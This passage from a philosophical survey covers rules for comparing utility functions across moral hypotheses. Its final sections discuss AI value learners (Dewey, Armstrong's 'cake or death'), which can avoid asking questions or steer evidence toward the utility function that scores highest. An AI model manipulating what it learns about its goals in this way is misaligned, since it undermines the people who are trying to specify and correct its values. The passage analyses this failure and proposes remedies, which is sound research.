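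They prefer to fix the scale once, over all the decisions the agent might face. Whether to tell a lie can then matter much more for a Kantian than for a utilitarian. This approach is much harder to apply, since the agent has to know where today's options fall among all possible options. They accept that difficulty because they are describing which choice is correct, not how to find it.

Fixing the range once has a stranger consequence, which they illustrate with a murderer at the door. Someone can save her family by lying to him. She has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 0.01 in an absolutist theory that sorts acts into permissible and forbidden. If the two theories have equal ranges, a lie is as bad under absolutism as the move from the best outcome to the worst is under utilitarianism. If her family has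 four members and saving each is worth one happy life, saving them all is worth 4 out of a range of 20 billion, or one five-billionth of the range. She should therefore tell the murderer the truth unless her credence in absolutism is below about one in five billion. Lockhart's own version avoids this result because it gives the two theories equal stakes in this decision, and utilitarianism has the higher credence.

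### An option that nobody would choose

The range rule can also fail within a single decision. Add to A, B and C an option D, worth −19 under H1 and 0.5 under H2. C is better than D under both hypotheses, so the agent has no reason to choose D. But H1's values now run from −19 to 1, a range of 20, while H2's range is still 1, so the rule sets *k* to 20. With H1's function unscaled, the weighted sums are 0.9 for A, 1.72 for B, 2 for C and −16.1 for D. The agent therefore chooses C, even though C is the worst of the original three under H1, which the agent considers 90% likely.

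The agent's choice depends on D's value under H1. The agent chooses A if D is worth more than −2.6, B if D is worth between −2.6 and −13.4, and C if D is worth less than −13.4. Somebody who wants the agent to choose C therefore only has to give it an option worth less than −13.4 under H1.

D gets this power because it isn't redundant. No lottery over A, B and C is as bad as D under H1, so the invariance axiom allows D to affect the ranking of the other options. The other rules don't escape either, if we count all options equally in the averages:

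| Quantity set to 1 | *k* with A, B, C | *k* with D added | Choice before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range | 1 | 20 | A, then C |
| Best minus average | 0.8 | 10.6 | A, then B |
| Average minus worst | 1.2 | 29.4 | A, then C |
| Variance | 1.06 | 24.0 | A, then C |
| Mean difference | 1 | 20.3 | A, then C |

We could first exclude every option that is worse than some other option under every hypothesis, which removes D. But if D were worth 1.01 under H2 instead of 0.5, it would be slightly better than C under that hypothesis and would not be excluded. H1's range would be 20 again, and the agent would still choose C. D's advantage of 0.01 over C under H2 would change the exchange rate roughly twentyfold.

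A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed, and then withdrew, a rule that rescales each hypothesis's utility function so that the gap between its favourite option and the option the agent actually chooses equals 1. An unchosen disaster then has no effect on the scale. But the smaller the original gap, the more the rule magnifies the function, so a hypothesis gains weight when the agent chooses an option close to its favourite. In the example with A, B and C, the rule endorses either A or C once the agent has chosen it, because choosing A leaves H1 with almost no gap and therefore an enormous weight, and choosing C does the same for H2.

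### A wish about something no action can affect

The opposite failure occurs when the range includes outcomes that the agent can't bring about. Suppose H1 also assigns 99 extra units to any world where the library of Alexandria survived. Its preferences among A, B and C are unchanged, but its values over all imaginable outcomes now run from 0, for C in a world where the library was lost, to 100, for A in a world where it survived. If the range covers all these outcomes, *k* becomes 100. H1 then loses nearly all its influence because of a preference that nobody can act on, and the agent chooses C.

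If the range covers only outcomes the agent can bring about, the library is lost in all of them. The wish then adds the same constant to every option, so H1's range is still 1 and the agent chooses A. Armstrong uses this form of the rule. His options are policies, and he measures the range between the best and the worst expected utility that a policy can achieve. When a commenter complained that the range rule lets wildly unrealistic outcomes determine behaviour, Armstrong replied that measuring expected utilities of policies makes this less of a problem.

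But which outcomes are within reach depends on what the agent can do. Suppose the example involves a disease instead of a library. A cure is worth 99 units under H1 and nothing under H2, and at first the agent has no way to find one, so it chooses A. Then it acquires a laboratory that makes a cure possible. H1's range grows from 1 to 100, and the agent develops the cure and switches from A to C. H1 has lost its influence over the choice among A, B and C, and the cure doesn't make this a fair trade, because H2 never gave the agent a reason to forgo the cure.

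### Testing the rules against axioms

Each rule fails in some example, so Armstrong, Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill compared the rules by the general requirements they meet. Armstrong reports the results in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. The four considered only rules that normalize each function without using the other functions or any of the probabilities. This excludes bargaining solutions such as Nash's, because the scaling they imply for one function depends on the others. They set aside functions on which every policy has the same expected utility. They also required symmetry, meaning that relabelling the policies should make no difference if the averages weight every policy equally. All five rules in the table above meet these conditions but differ on three others.

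A rule should give opposite utility functions the same unit, so that they cancel out when they are equally probable. Suppose nine of ten options are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0 under one hypothesis, and the values are reversed under an equally probable one. The best value exceeds the average by 0.1 under the first hypothesis and by 0.9 under the second, so the best-minus-average rule gives the first nine times the weight, and the agent avoids the tenth option.

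A second requirement is that duplicate options make no difference. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the agent can carry out C in ten ways that differ only in the colour of ink on a form, a difference that matters under neither hypothesis. Listing all ten lowers the average under H1 to 0.15 and raises it under H2 to 0.875. The best-minus-average rule then sets *k* to 0.85/0.125 = 6.8, and the agent switches from A to B. With twenty-two colours, it would switch to C. Duplicates never change the best or worst value, so they do not affect the range.

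The agent could avoid the problem by dividing C's original probability among the ten copies. It would then need to know which options are copies and how much probability each distinct option should have.

The third requirement concerns irrelevant observations. Suppose an agent is equally likely to work at a hospital or a school, and that only the hospital matters under H1 and only the school under H2. If it goes to the school, it will also see a distant star in one of a hundred equally likely shades. The star has no value under either hypothesis, but a policy can now specify a different action for each shade. A policy picked at random will mix good and bad actions, so the policies' expected utilities under H2 cluster around the average, and their standard deviation falls to a tenth of what it was. Under the variance rule, H2's unit becomes ten times as large, while H1's stays the same. The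 range doesn't change, because the best policy takes the best action whatever the shade, and the worst policy takes the worst.

| | Range | Best minus average | Average minus worst | Variance | Mean difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposite functions get the same unit | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Duplicates have no effect | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Irrelevant observations have no effect | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

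Armstrong considers the last row a serious worry for the variance and mean-difference rules, because an agent using them could never safely ignore a detail that is unimportant under all its hypotheses.

The range rule meets every requirement in the table. Armstrong was surprised that this normalization, which he calls the "dumbest", did so well, and he still has doubts about it. He sees no clear reason why the worst possible outcome should help to set the unit, and he suspects that using it invites extortion. He finds the best-minus-average rule most appealing, because the job of an agent with one utility function is to get from what a random policy would achieve to what the best policy would. He concludes that the work failed in a certain sense, since no rule was clearly superior to the others in every way. Under the impossibility theorems, any rule that met the full independence condition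 would have had to make one hypothesis a dictator or accept options that are worse under every hypothesis.

### Two hypotheses that mirror each other

The shape of the functions does settle the unit in one case, where the two hypotheses are equally probable and H2's value for B is 0.8 instead of 0.5. H1 then assigns A, B and C the values 1, 0.8 and 0, and H2 assigns them 0, 0.8 and 1. Swapping the labels of A and C turns each function into the other. If the agent knows only the functions and the options, nothing distinguishes the hypotheses, and any *k* other than 1 would favour one of them arbitrarily. So *k* is 1, and the agent chooses B.

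Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, calls this the one clear and easy case, but a fragile one. If the probabilities are 49% and 51%, the hypotheses are no longer interchangeable, and symmetry alone does not determine the unit.

Armstrong then tries to extend the argument to two functions that, after suitable rescaling, assign the same five values (−1, 0.5, 2, 3 and 3.5) to five options in different orders. He suggests describing the agent as certain of a single utility function but unsure which option leads to which of the five results. Expected utility theory handles this ordinary uncertainty about consequences at any probabilities, so the agent should add the two rescaled functions, each multiplied by its probability. All five rules in the tables agree with this if they count the options equally, because the best value, the worst value, the average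 and the spread depend only on which values occur.

Cotton-Barratt replied that Armstrong seemed to be getting something for nothing by turning a kind of uncertainty we can't handle into one we can. He guessed that the result depended on how Armstrong had paired the options with the results, and that another pairing would give different advice. Armstrong answered, correctly, that every pairing gives the same advice. The problem is instead in treating the uncertain person as having one utility function. Someone who doesn't know which of two cups holds the tea wants tea equally whichever cup it is in, so one function covers both cases. But a person unsure whether pleasure or beauty is what matters may have a function for each, with the same five values. Treating these as one function assumes that the best result matters as much if pleasure is the right goal as if beauty is, and so assumes the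 exchange rate between them.

The same doubt applies to exact symmetry if the agent has other information. On the view that moral theories are rival claims about one scale of value, two theories with mirror-image utility functions could still differ in how much is at stake. Symmetry fixes the unit only for an agent with no evidence about those stakes.

### Equal say as the principle

All these rules treat some feature of each function as equally important under every hypothesis. One can defend this without claiming to know how large the stakes really are. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord appeal to the principle that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over the agent's decisions, which they call the principle of equal say. They want a way of handling moral uncertainty that is neutral between theories, so that an agent who is very confident in a theory doesn't generally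 end up doing what that theory condemns.

They illustrate the danger with a person who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism. The remaining credence goes to a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If we match the two theories on the value of a life, this person should let billions die rather than tell a lie.

Equal ranges do limit this kind of domination. No two options can differ by more than 1 on any function, so a hypothesis with a probability of one in a trillion can change their comparison by at most one trillionth. When the agent added the functions as written, that probability was enough for exponential utilitarianism to outweigh everything else. With equal ranges, it matters only when the other hypotheses are almost evenly balanced. But "almost evenly" is relative to the full range of each function. In the case of the murderer, four lives were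 so small a part of the utilitarian range that a tiny credence in absolutism outweighed them.

An obvious objection is that we owe fairness to people, not to theories, and that if little is at stake under a theory, the agent should represent it as having low stakes. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord acknowledge this objection, and disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They find the principle promising for two more modest purposes: to put theories on a common scale when there is no fact about how they compare, and to limit the influence of theories with enormous stakes even when there is such a fact.

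Economists who defend the range rule for people acknowledge its moral content. In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) measure how strongly a person prefers one lottery to another as a difference between two probabilities. If Ann finds the first lottery as good as a 70% chance of her best outcome (with her worst otherwise), and the second as good as a 40% chance, her preference has a strength of 0.3. Their impartiality axiom requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries when two people have opposing preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. Added to Harsanyi's premises, this axiom gives everyone the same weight, provided that each person's utility can vary independently of the others'.

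Karni and Weymark call their measure a normative judgement. It treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being even if they do not, and they cite Robbins for the view that this is a matter of ethics. People's equal moral standing is a reason to make that judgement. The Brahmin in Robbins's story should not get ten times the weight even if he is, as he claims, ten times as capable of happiness. The agent already expresses how seriously it takes a hypothesis by assigning it a probability. Because hypotheses have no moral standing, it needs some other reason to assume that the stakes are equal across them.

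An agent can have such a reason if it has no evidence about the stakes and must act, because equal influence is then less arbitrary than the units the functions happened to come in. However, the principle yields different rules depending on how we measure influence. The argument for the variance rule used straight-line distance from a uniform function. If we use the largest gap on any single option instead, we get the range rule. If we add up the gaps on all the options, we get a rule that equalizes the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also consider voting power, the chance that a little extra credence in a theory would change the decision. Equalizing that chance gives the mean-difference rule. If we also count how much each change would matter to the theory, we get the variance rule again, which they tentatively prefer because both lines of argument support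 it.

The choice of measure can change the exchange rate between two hypotheses by a factor of hundreds. Suppose there are 1,000 options. The first hypothesis values half of them at 1 and half at 0, like a theory that divides acts into permitted and forbidden. The second values one option at 1, one at 0 and the other 998 at 0.5. The range rule counts the step from worst to best equally under both hypotheses. The variance rule counts it about 22 times as much under the second hypothesis as under the first, the mean-difference rule about 250 times as much, and equalizing the average distance from the median 500 times as much. Each rule gives the two hypotheses equal influence, under its own reasonable definition of influence.

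## Fixing units by preferences that span the hypotheses, 1983 to 2025

One can ask the agent what it prefers when it is unsure, instead of measuring the functions. For example, a diner might think it 70% likely that eating meat is fine and 30% likely that it is wrong. If it is fine, a burger is worth 1 and a salad 0. If it is wrong, the burger is worth 0 and the salad *k*. The weighted sum is 0.7 for the burger and 0.3*k* for the salad, so she should order the salad if *k* is above 7/3.

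She can find *k* by asking how likely it would have to be that meat is wrong for her to be indifferent between the two dishes. If she answers 20%, then 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × *k*, so *k* is 4 and she should order the salad. If she answers 40%, *k* is 1.5 and she should order the burger. Neither hypothesis determines her answer. On this view, the exchange rate is a further fact about her preferences, just as an agent's attitude to gambles between tea and milk goes beyond its ranking of the drinks.

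A normalization rule implies an answer to the same question without using her judgement. With only these two options, the range rule, the variance rule and their rivals all set *k* to 1, which makes her indifferent at exactly 50%. If she would give up the burger at 20%, applying the rule replaces her judgement with one that nobody made. A defender of the rule can reply that many people have no such judgement. But then the rule determines how cautious the diner should be about doing wrong, and that needs its own defence, such as the principle of equal say.

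If the diner wavers between 20% and 40%, she can't simply average the two values of *k*, because the two-envelopes problem returns.

### One ranking of hypothesis–outcome pairs

The diner's answer compares a burger if meat is fine with a salad if meat is wrong. Economists analyze such comparisons using a theory called state-dependent utility. In Leonard Savage's 1954 version of decision theory, an outcome has the same utility in every state of the world. State-dependent theory lets the utility vary with the state, so a hike can be worth more in sunshine than in rain. *Uncertain Values* (Riedener 2021) applies this idea to uncertainty about which outcomes are morally better, using states that differ in which moral theory is correct.

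Suppose the agent ranks all lotteries whose prizes are pairs (*H*ᵢ, *o*), meaning that hypothesis *H*ᵢ is right and outcome *o* occurs, and its ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The theorem then provides a single utility function *U*(*i*, *o*) for all the pairs, so the hypotheses share a unit.

So far, *U* need not have anything to do with the hypotheses. One more premise connects them: an agent that is certain of a hypothesis ranks gambles as that hypothesis does. Look only at the lotteries in which *H*ᵢ has probability 1. There, the expected values of *U*(*i*, *o*) and of *u*ᵢ(*o*) must produce the same ranking, so by the uniqueness clause

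*U*(*i*, *o*) = *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*o*) + *b*ᵢ, with *a*ᵢ positive.

If the hypotheses have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, an option that leads to *o* has the expected value *p*₁(*a*₁*u*₁(*o*) + *b*₁) + … + *p*ₙ(*a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*o*) + *b*ₙ). This is the weighted sum, except that the agent's ranking now determines the ratios between the units. The ranking also determines the constants relative to one another, although they cancel in comparisons between options that don't affect the probabilities.

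Riedener gives an example of how one comparison can set the exchange rate between two theories. In one prospect, a woman called Maria dies if theory *T*₁ is right, and nothing happens otherwise. In another, she dies only if *T*₂ is right. Suppose the agent finds the prospects equally bad when *T*₁ has a probability of 2/3 and *T*₂ a probability of 1/3. Then 2/3 of the loss under *T*₁ equals 1/3 of the loss under *T*₂, so Maria's death is twice as bad under *T*₂.

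### The premises

Riedener's basic theorem has three premises:

- Each moral theory's ranking of lotteries over outcomes satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The overall ranking, which covers lotteries over theory–outcome pairs, satisfies them too.
- The overall ranking respects unanimity. Take two lotteries that give each theory the same probability. If they are equally good under every theory with a positive probability, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good under all of these theories and better under some, it is better overall.

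It follows that one function represents both the overall ranking and every theory's ranking. Riedener uses this function to define comparisons between theories. A difference under one theory is twice as large as a difference under another if and only if it is twice as large in the function. Given this definition, the agent must maximize the probability-weighted sum of values.

Riedener's argument resembles Harsanyi's, with theories in place of people. But Riedener's overall ranking includes lotteries that give the theories different probabilities. This makes it possible to split each weight into a probability and a unit, which Harsanyi's theorem does not allow.

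The unanimity premise is easier to accept here than in welfare economics. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve compare giving two people 20 units of welfare each with a coin toss that gives one of them 31 and the other 10. Each person's expected welfare from the toss is 20.5, so the unanimity premise favours it. An egalitarian may still object that the toss is certain to leave one person much worse off than the other. Riedener finds no convincing counterpart of this objection for theories, since a theory, unlike a person, isn't harmed by doing badly.

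Independence is more contentious, because it rules out hedging for its own sake. Suppose two theories are equally likely. One option is worth 30 under *T*₁ and 0 under *T*₂, and another is worth 0 under *T*₁ and 31 under *T*₂. A cautious agent might take the square root of an option's expected value under each theory before averaging over the theories. This agent scores the options at about 2.74 and 2.78, but a coin toss between them at about 3.90, because the toss has positive expected value under both theories. Independence implies that a coin toss between two options can't be better than the better option. Riedener's case against the cautious agent rests largely on the intuitive appeal of that principle, but someone who thinks each theory should get some share of the value already has a reason to doubt it.

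Riedener considers completeness the least plausible of the axioms. An agent may be unsure whether only pleasure matters or whether breaking a promise is also bad in itself. Completeness requires that some exact number of hangnails would be as bad, if only pleasure mattered, as the broken promise would be if promises mattered too. Riedener doubts that such a number always exists, and develops a further theorem that does not assume completeness.

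Andrew Sepielli objected that it is circular to define comparisons between theories by the overall ranking, because doing so assumes without argument that one should maximize expected value. Riedener answers that the axioms already establish most of this. Once they hold, the only alternative is that some theory has a constant extra multiplier on top of its probability and its values, and the definition excludes only that. This is a good defence of the formula, but the axioms establish so much only because one of them, completeness, assumes that the agent has already answered every question like the diner's.

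### Why choices don't separate probabilities from units

The diner found her exchange rate by imagining probabilities other than her own. She makes all her actual choices at her actual credences, and economists have long known that such choices reveal little. Suppose a farmer is indifferent between winning £10 if there is a drought and winning £10 if there isn't. He may think a drought is 50% likely and value a pound equally either way, or he may think a drought is 25% likely and value a pound three times as much in a drought, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1.

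*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) states the general result for two states: any probability strictly between 0 and 1 fits the same preferences if one rescales the utilities to match. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes this as a duality, in which one can calculate the agent's beliefs after setting the units equal, or the units if one knows the beliefs. *The shape of incomplete preferences* points out that even when a single utility function fits every state, the true scale could still vary with the state, and that such variation "would have exactly the same effects as beliefs". It cites several works for a fuller discussion, including a 1983 paper by Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind.

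The same problem arises for value hypotheses. Suppose one agent gives H1 and H2 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and units of 1 and 9, while a second agent gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and units of 1 and 1. Multiplying each probability by its unit gives effective weights of 0.9 and 0.9 for the first agent, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the second. Apart from added constants, the first agent's totals are always 1.8 times the second's, so the two agents always make the same choice. With the earlier options A, B and C, both choose B. In general, replacing the probabilities *p*ᵢ with any other positive probabilities *q*ᵢ leaves every choice unchanged if each unit *a*ᵢ is also replaced with *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ.

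Watching the agents learn doesn't help. If both see an observation that is twice as likely under H2 as under H1, the ratio of effective weights goes from 1:1 to 1:2 for both. They also agree about which evidence is worth having. Write *P*(*e*|*H*ᵢ) for the probability of observation *e* if *H*ᵢ is right. Before observing anything, the agent's best option has the value

max over *o* of Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*o*).

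If it can choose after seeing the evidence, it expects

Σₑ max over *o* of Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ*P*(*e*|*H*ᵢ)*u*ᵢ(*o*).

The difference between the two is the value of the evidence. The probabilities and units appear only as products, so the agents value all evidence alike, apart from the common factor of 1.8. (This assumes that the agent's options don't influence which evidence it gets.)

For example, suppose a test would reveal which hypothesis is right. Without it, the first agent chooses B and expects 1.17. With it, the agent chooses A if H1 is right and C if H2 is right, and expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. The test raises the second agent's expectation from 0.65 to 1. If taking the test subtracts 0.3 from each hypothesis's function as originally written, both agents take it. If it subtracts 0.4, neither does.

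Not even bets on the test's result would distinguish the agents. The first is 90% sure that the test will favour H1, while the second thinks the two results are equally likely. Each could be offered a prize worth 1 on both original functions. The first agent would be indifferent between winning it if the test favours H1 and winning it if the test favours H2, because 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. The second would also be indifferent, because 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 × 1.

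### Judgements at stipulated probabilities

Riedener separates the two factors with a second theorem, which uses three sets of judgements. The agent ranks outcomes under each theory, ranks prospects on the supposition that the theories have stipulated probabilities, as the diner did, and ranks prospects without any stipulation, so that its own credences apply. The judgements at stipulated probabilities yield the units, and the unstipulated judgements yield the products of units and credences. Dividing the products by the units gives the credences up to a common factor, which is fixed because the credences must add up to 1. An additional axiom requires that the two sets of rankings of prospects differ only because the probabilities do.

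In Riedener's example, a person is deciding whether to become a vegan, which they believe would raise animal welfare by some amount and lower human welfare by 60% of that amount. Under one theory, animal welfare matters as much as human welfare, and under a rival theory, it matters half as much. When the theories are stipulated to have probabilities of one half each, the person finds it equally bad to risk Maria's death under either, so human welfare has the same value under both. When no probabilities are stipulated, the person finds it equally bad to let two people die if the equal-weight theory is right and to let one person die if the half-weight theory is right. Their credence in the equal-weight theory must therefore be half their credence in its rival, so the credences are 1/3 and 2/3.

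Going vegan is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 under the equal-weight theory and 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 under the half-weight theory. The weighted sum is 1/3 × 0.4 − 2/3 × 0.1 = 1/15, so the person should go vegan, even though doing so has negative value under the theory they find more probable.

The method depends on people being able to make the stipulated judgements. Riedener suggests imagining that God picked the true theory with a random device whose chances we know. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) also relies on hypothetical preferences, not actual choices alone. It uses the preferences an agent would have on various suppositions, and needs an extra condition of agreement among them to get a unique belief.

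An agent who only needs to choose can leave the product of each theory's probability and scale undivided. Riedener also sketches an approach in which an agent gives each moral theory a single weight, without asking how much of it is probability. He prefers to separate the two because credences should fit the evidence. We can then criticize someone for finding a theory more plausible than the arguments warrant, which is harder to express if we know only that the theory has a weight of 0.9.

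### An answer for those who have the preferences

For the diner who would stop eating meat at 20%, this approach answers the question by giving her a procedure for finding the exchange rate. It also lets her check her answers. With three hypotheses, for example, a direct comparison of H1 and H3 should agree with the rate that her other two comparisons imply. If it doesn't, at least one of her judgements has to change.

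It gives much less help to a person who doesn't know what to prefer. The axioms exclude some combinations of judgements but, as Riedener acknowledges, no single judgement by itself. Indifference at 20%, 2% or 98% is permissible. Brian Hedden reports that he has few if any intuitions about which options are better in light of moral uncertainty, and suspects that most people are in the same position.

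Riedener thinks Hedden is too pessimistic, because people who are unsure whether equality matters would still, if pressed, prefer an equal distribution of welfare to a grossly unequal one with a marginally higher total. That seems right, but almost any exchange rate supports this judgement, so it doesn't help when two plausible rates give different answers. Riedener adds that a missing intuition may be a sign that there is no precise fact to find. That may also be true, but then the ranking is incomplete, and the agent has a range of exchange rates instead of one.

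Coherence alone would also permit some implausible rates. Riedener considers a theory on which it is best for you to do whatever you please. Someone with a tiny credence in this theory could give it an enormous unit, always do as they please, and satisfy every axiom. To rule this out, he appeals to norms of reasonable belief, which favor hypotheses that are simple, fit your other beliefs, and change your views no more than the evidence requires. For example, if you come to suspect that beauty has value in addition to pleasure, the simplest assumption is that pleasure is worth as much as before.

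This amounts to matching the two theories on a case they share. It works for the same pairs of theories as before, and it provides equally little guidance about a theory of pleasure and a theory of accomplishment that have nothing in common. The preference view explains what an exchange rate is, but it doesn't provide reasons for choosing one rate over another.

### What designers would have to supply

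A machine that holds probabilities over utility functions has no preferences about pairs of hypotheses and outcomes unless its designers provide them or a way to learn them. Designers who add the functions as written provide these preferences by accident. To provide them deliberately, designers need a judgement like the diner's for every independent exchange rate, and the people they consult may disagree about each one.

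Designers could instead infer the rates from people's choices, but they would recover only effective weights, each the product of a credence and a unit. Suppose people act on credences of 0.9 and 0.1 and units of 1 and 9. Their effective weights are equal, so a designer might wrongly conclude that the units are equal too. If the machine then multiplies these supposedly equal units by its own credences of 0.9 and 0.1, it counts the probabilities twice and chooses A, whereas those people would have chosen B. The designer can avoid the mistake by treating the inferred numbers as complete weights, to be updated only on new evidence, or by asking people to judge cases with stipulated probabilities.

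Learning from people doesn't guarantee that there is a coherent ranking to learn, either. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that the conflicts between ethical principles will reappear in human supervisors' pairwise comparisons of outcomes. He also doubts that a fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare makes sense. Like Hedden, he points out that the total would far outweigh the average in a large enough population.

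### Leaving the weights open

An agent can also decline to fix an exchange rate. Levi's 1990 rule permits any option that is best under at least one weighting of the agent's values. In the A, B and C example, let *w* be H1's share of the total effective weight. A is best when *w* is above 5/7, B when it is between 5/13 and 5/7, and C when it is below 5/13, so the rule permits all three.

Levi's rule still excludes more options than unanimity does. Suppose a fourth option, F, is worth 0.9 under H1 and 0.2 under H2 (with H2's unit at 1). None of the other three beats F under both hypotheses, so unanimity does not exclude it. But a coin toss between A and B has an expected value of 0.9 under H1 and 0.25 under H2, so at every weighting at least one of A and B does better than F, and Levi's rule excludes F.

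London and Mohseni explain that if several options remain, Levi lets the agent apply second-order values to them, and then further levels of values if those conflict too. For example, an agent that wants to avoid the worst option under any hypothesis would pick B from A, B and C. No single utility function can represent some of the choices that follow this procedure.

Leaving the weights open is risky when an agent makes several decisions one at a time. In the earlier example, the agent favoured strangers on Monday and itself on Tuesday. Levi's rule permits each choice, but together they leave both the strangers and the agent worse off than the opposite choices would have. If the agent applies the rule to plans for both days, the rule excludes this combination because no weighting makes it best.

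Eckersley recommends incomplete rankings for machines that make high-stakes decisions. His argument starts from impossibility theorems in population ethics, in which attractive principles rank a series of possible worlds in a circle. A ranking can avoid the circle by leaving at least two comparisons open. If only one were open, the others would settle it by transitivity.

A machine with such a ranking needs a policy for options it can't compare. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option and researching the question further, and he concedes that none is ideal. He also considers giving the machine a probability that one outcome is better than another. The machine could then take the option most likely to be best if that option leads by enough, and otherwise ask for supervision. This rule needs no exchange rate, because it ignores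 how much better one outcome is than another. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, A leads by a wide margin however large H2's unit is.

For Levi, inquiry into one's values means finding their relative weights. London and Mohseni describe another kind of inquiry, in which the agent divides a vaguely described option into more specific ones. In their opening example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange, and sharing it looks no better to either than fighting over it. Then they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

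London and Mohseni prove that such refinement raises expected utility under two main conditions. The value the agent now gives an option must equal the value it expects to give that option after reflection, and the agent must be unsure what reflection will reveal. Suppose an option worth 5 turns out to consist of two equally likely versions, worth 8 and 2. The agent can now choose the version worth 8, whereas before refining the option it had to accept the average. The proof measures the gain with one utility function that already combines the agent's values, so it assumes an exchange rate between them and can't provide one. London and Mohseni say their approach also works within Levi's framework.

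Refinement can nonetheless make the exchange rate matter less. Suppose option B, worth 0.8 under H1 and 0.5*k* under H2, turns out to have two equally likely versions, one worth 1 and 0.9*k* and the other worth 0.6 and 0.1*k*. With credences of 0.9 in H1 and 0.1 in H2, the better version beats A at every *k* and beats C at every *k* below 90. The original B was best only when *k* was between 3.6 and 14.4. But if the two versions are instead worth 0.95 and 0.1*k*, and 0.65 and 0.9*k*, A is still the best option when *k* is below 3.5, so the agent still has to know whether *k* is below that threshold.

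## When the zero point matters: agents whose actions affect what they learn, 2011 to 2020

An agent can ignore the zero points of its utility functions if each hypothesis has the same probability whichever option the agent takes, because adding a constant to a function then changes every option's total by the same amount. A machine that learns its goals from people while it works may not meet this condition, because its actions can affect what it learns.

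Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed the value learner as an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which a machine maximizes a reward signal. He argued that highly capable machines built to pursue rewards would often work against people. In a passage that LessWrong quotes, Dewey makes the probability of each function in the value learner's pool depend on the interaction history, which is the record of the agent's actions and observations. If *h* is a complete history, the agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

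Σₕ *P*(*h*|*a*) Σᵢ *P*(*H*ᵢ|*h*)*u*ᵢ(*h*).

The inner sum is the weighted sum, using the probabilities the agent would have at the end of that history. The outer sum averages over the histories that might follow the action. The formula doesn't set a unit or a zero point, so Dewey in effect assumes that every function in the pool already has both.

If we add a constant *b*ᵢ to each function, the total for action *a* rises by

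Σᵢ *P*(*i*|*a*)*b*ᵢ,

where *P*(*i*|*a*) is the probability that the agent expects *H*ᵢ to end up with if it takes action *a*. This amount can differ between actions, and then the constants don't cancel.

Suppose Act 1 leaves H1 and H2 with probability 0.5 each and is worth 1 under both. Act 2 steers the evidence so that H1 ends with probability 0.9, and it is worth 0.8 under both.

| | Act 1 | Act 2 |
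| --- | --- | --- |
| Functions as first written | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| 10 added to H1's function | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 1 = 6 | 0.9 × 10.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 9.8 |

With the original functions, the agent chooses Act 1. Adding 10 to every value of H1's function leaves the preferences under H1 unchanged, but the agent switches to Act 2, which is worse under both hypotheses. Any constant above 0.5 has the same effect. If the probabilities were fixed, no choice of units or constants could make the agent choose an act that is worse under both hypotheses. Subtracting 10 from H1's function instead gives the agent a motive to steer the evidence against H1.

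Even a slight change in the probabilities can outweigh a large loss of utility. If an act raises H1's probability by 0.01 but lowers utility by 1 unit under both hypotheses, the agent still prefers it when H1's constant exceeds H2's by more than 100. Only the differences between the constants matter, because the probabilities add up to 1 after every act. An agent with *n* hypotheses therefore has *n* − 1 free constants in addition to its *n* − 1 exchange rates.

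### Cake or death

In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong illustrates the problem with a hypothetical agent that assigns equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask which function is right.

A badly designed agent judges its later actions by its present probabilities. If it asks, it will end up baking one cake or causing three deaths, with equal probability. At even weights these are worth 0.5 and 1.5, or 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth 1.5, so it avoids asking. An agent that judges each future by the probabilities it would have there expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 from asking, so it asks. (Armstrong remarks that Dewey's formula mixes the two approaches when worlds differ in ways the agent can't observe.)

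The second agent still goes wrong if it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking then leads to one cake and certainty that cakes are what matters, which is worth 1. Not asking keeps the two functions evenly weighted and is worth 1.5, so the agent does not ask. Armstrong does not vary the zero points, but here too they can change the agent's choice. If we add 2 to the cake function, asking is worth 3 and not asking is worth 2.5, so the agent asks.

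Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For any action the agent considers, each function's expected probability afterwards must equal its current probability. The agent can still learn, because a question with two equally likely answers may move a probability from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, and the average is still 0.5. But an agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already be certain of the cake function.

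Under this condition, *P*(*i*|*a*) is the current probability *p*ᵢ for every action. The constants then add the same Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*b*ᵢ to every total, so the zero points are irrelevant again. Act 2 violates the condition because it raises the probability of H1 from 0.5 to an expected 0.9.

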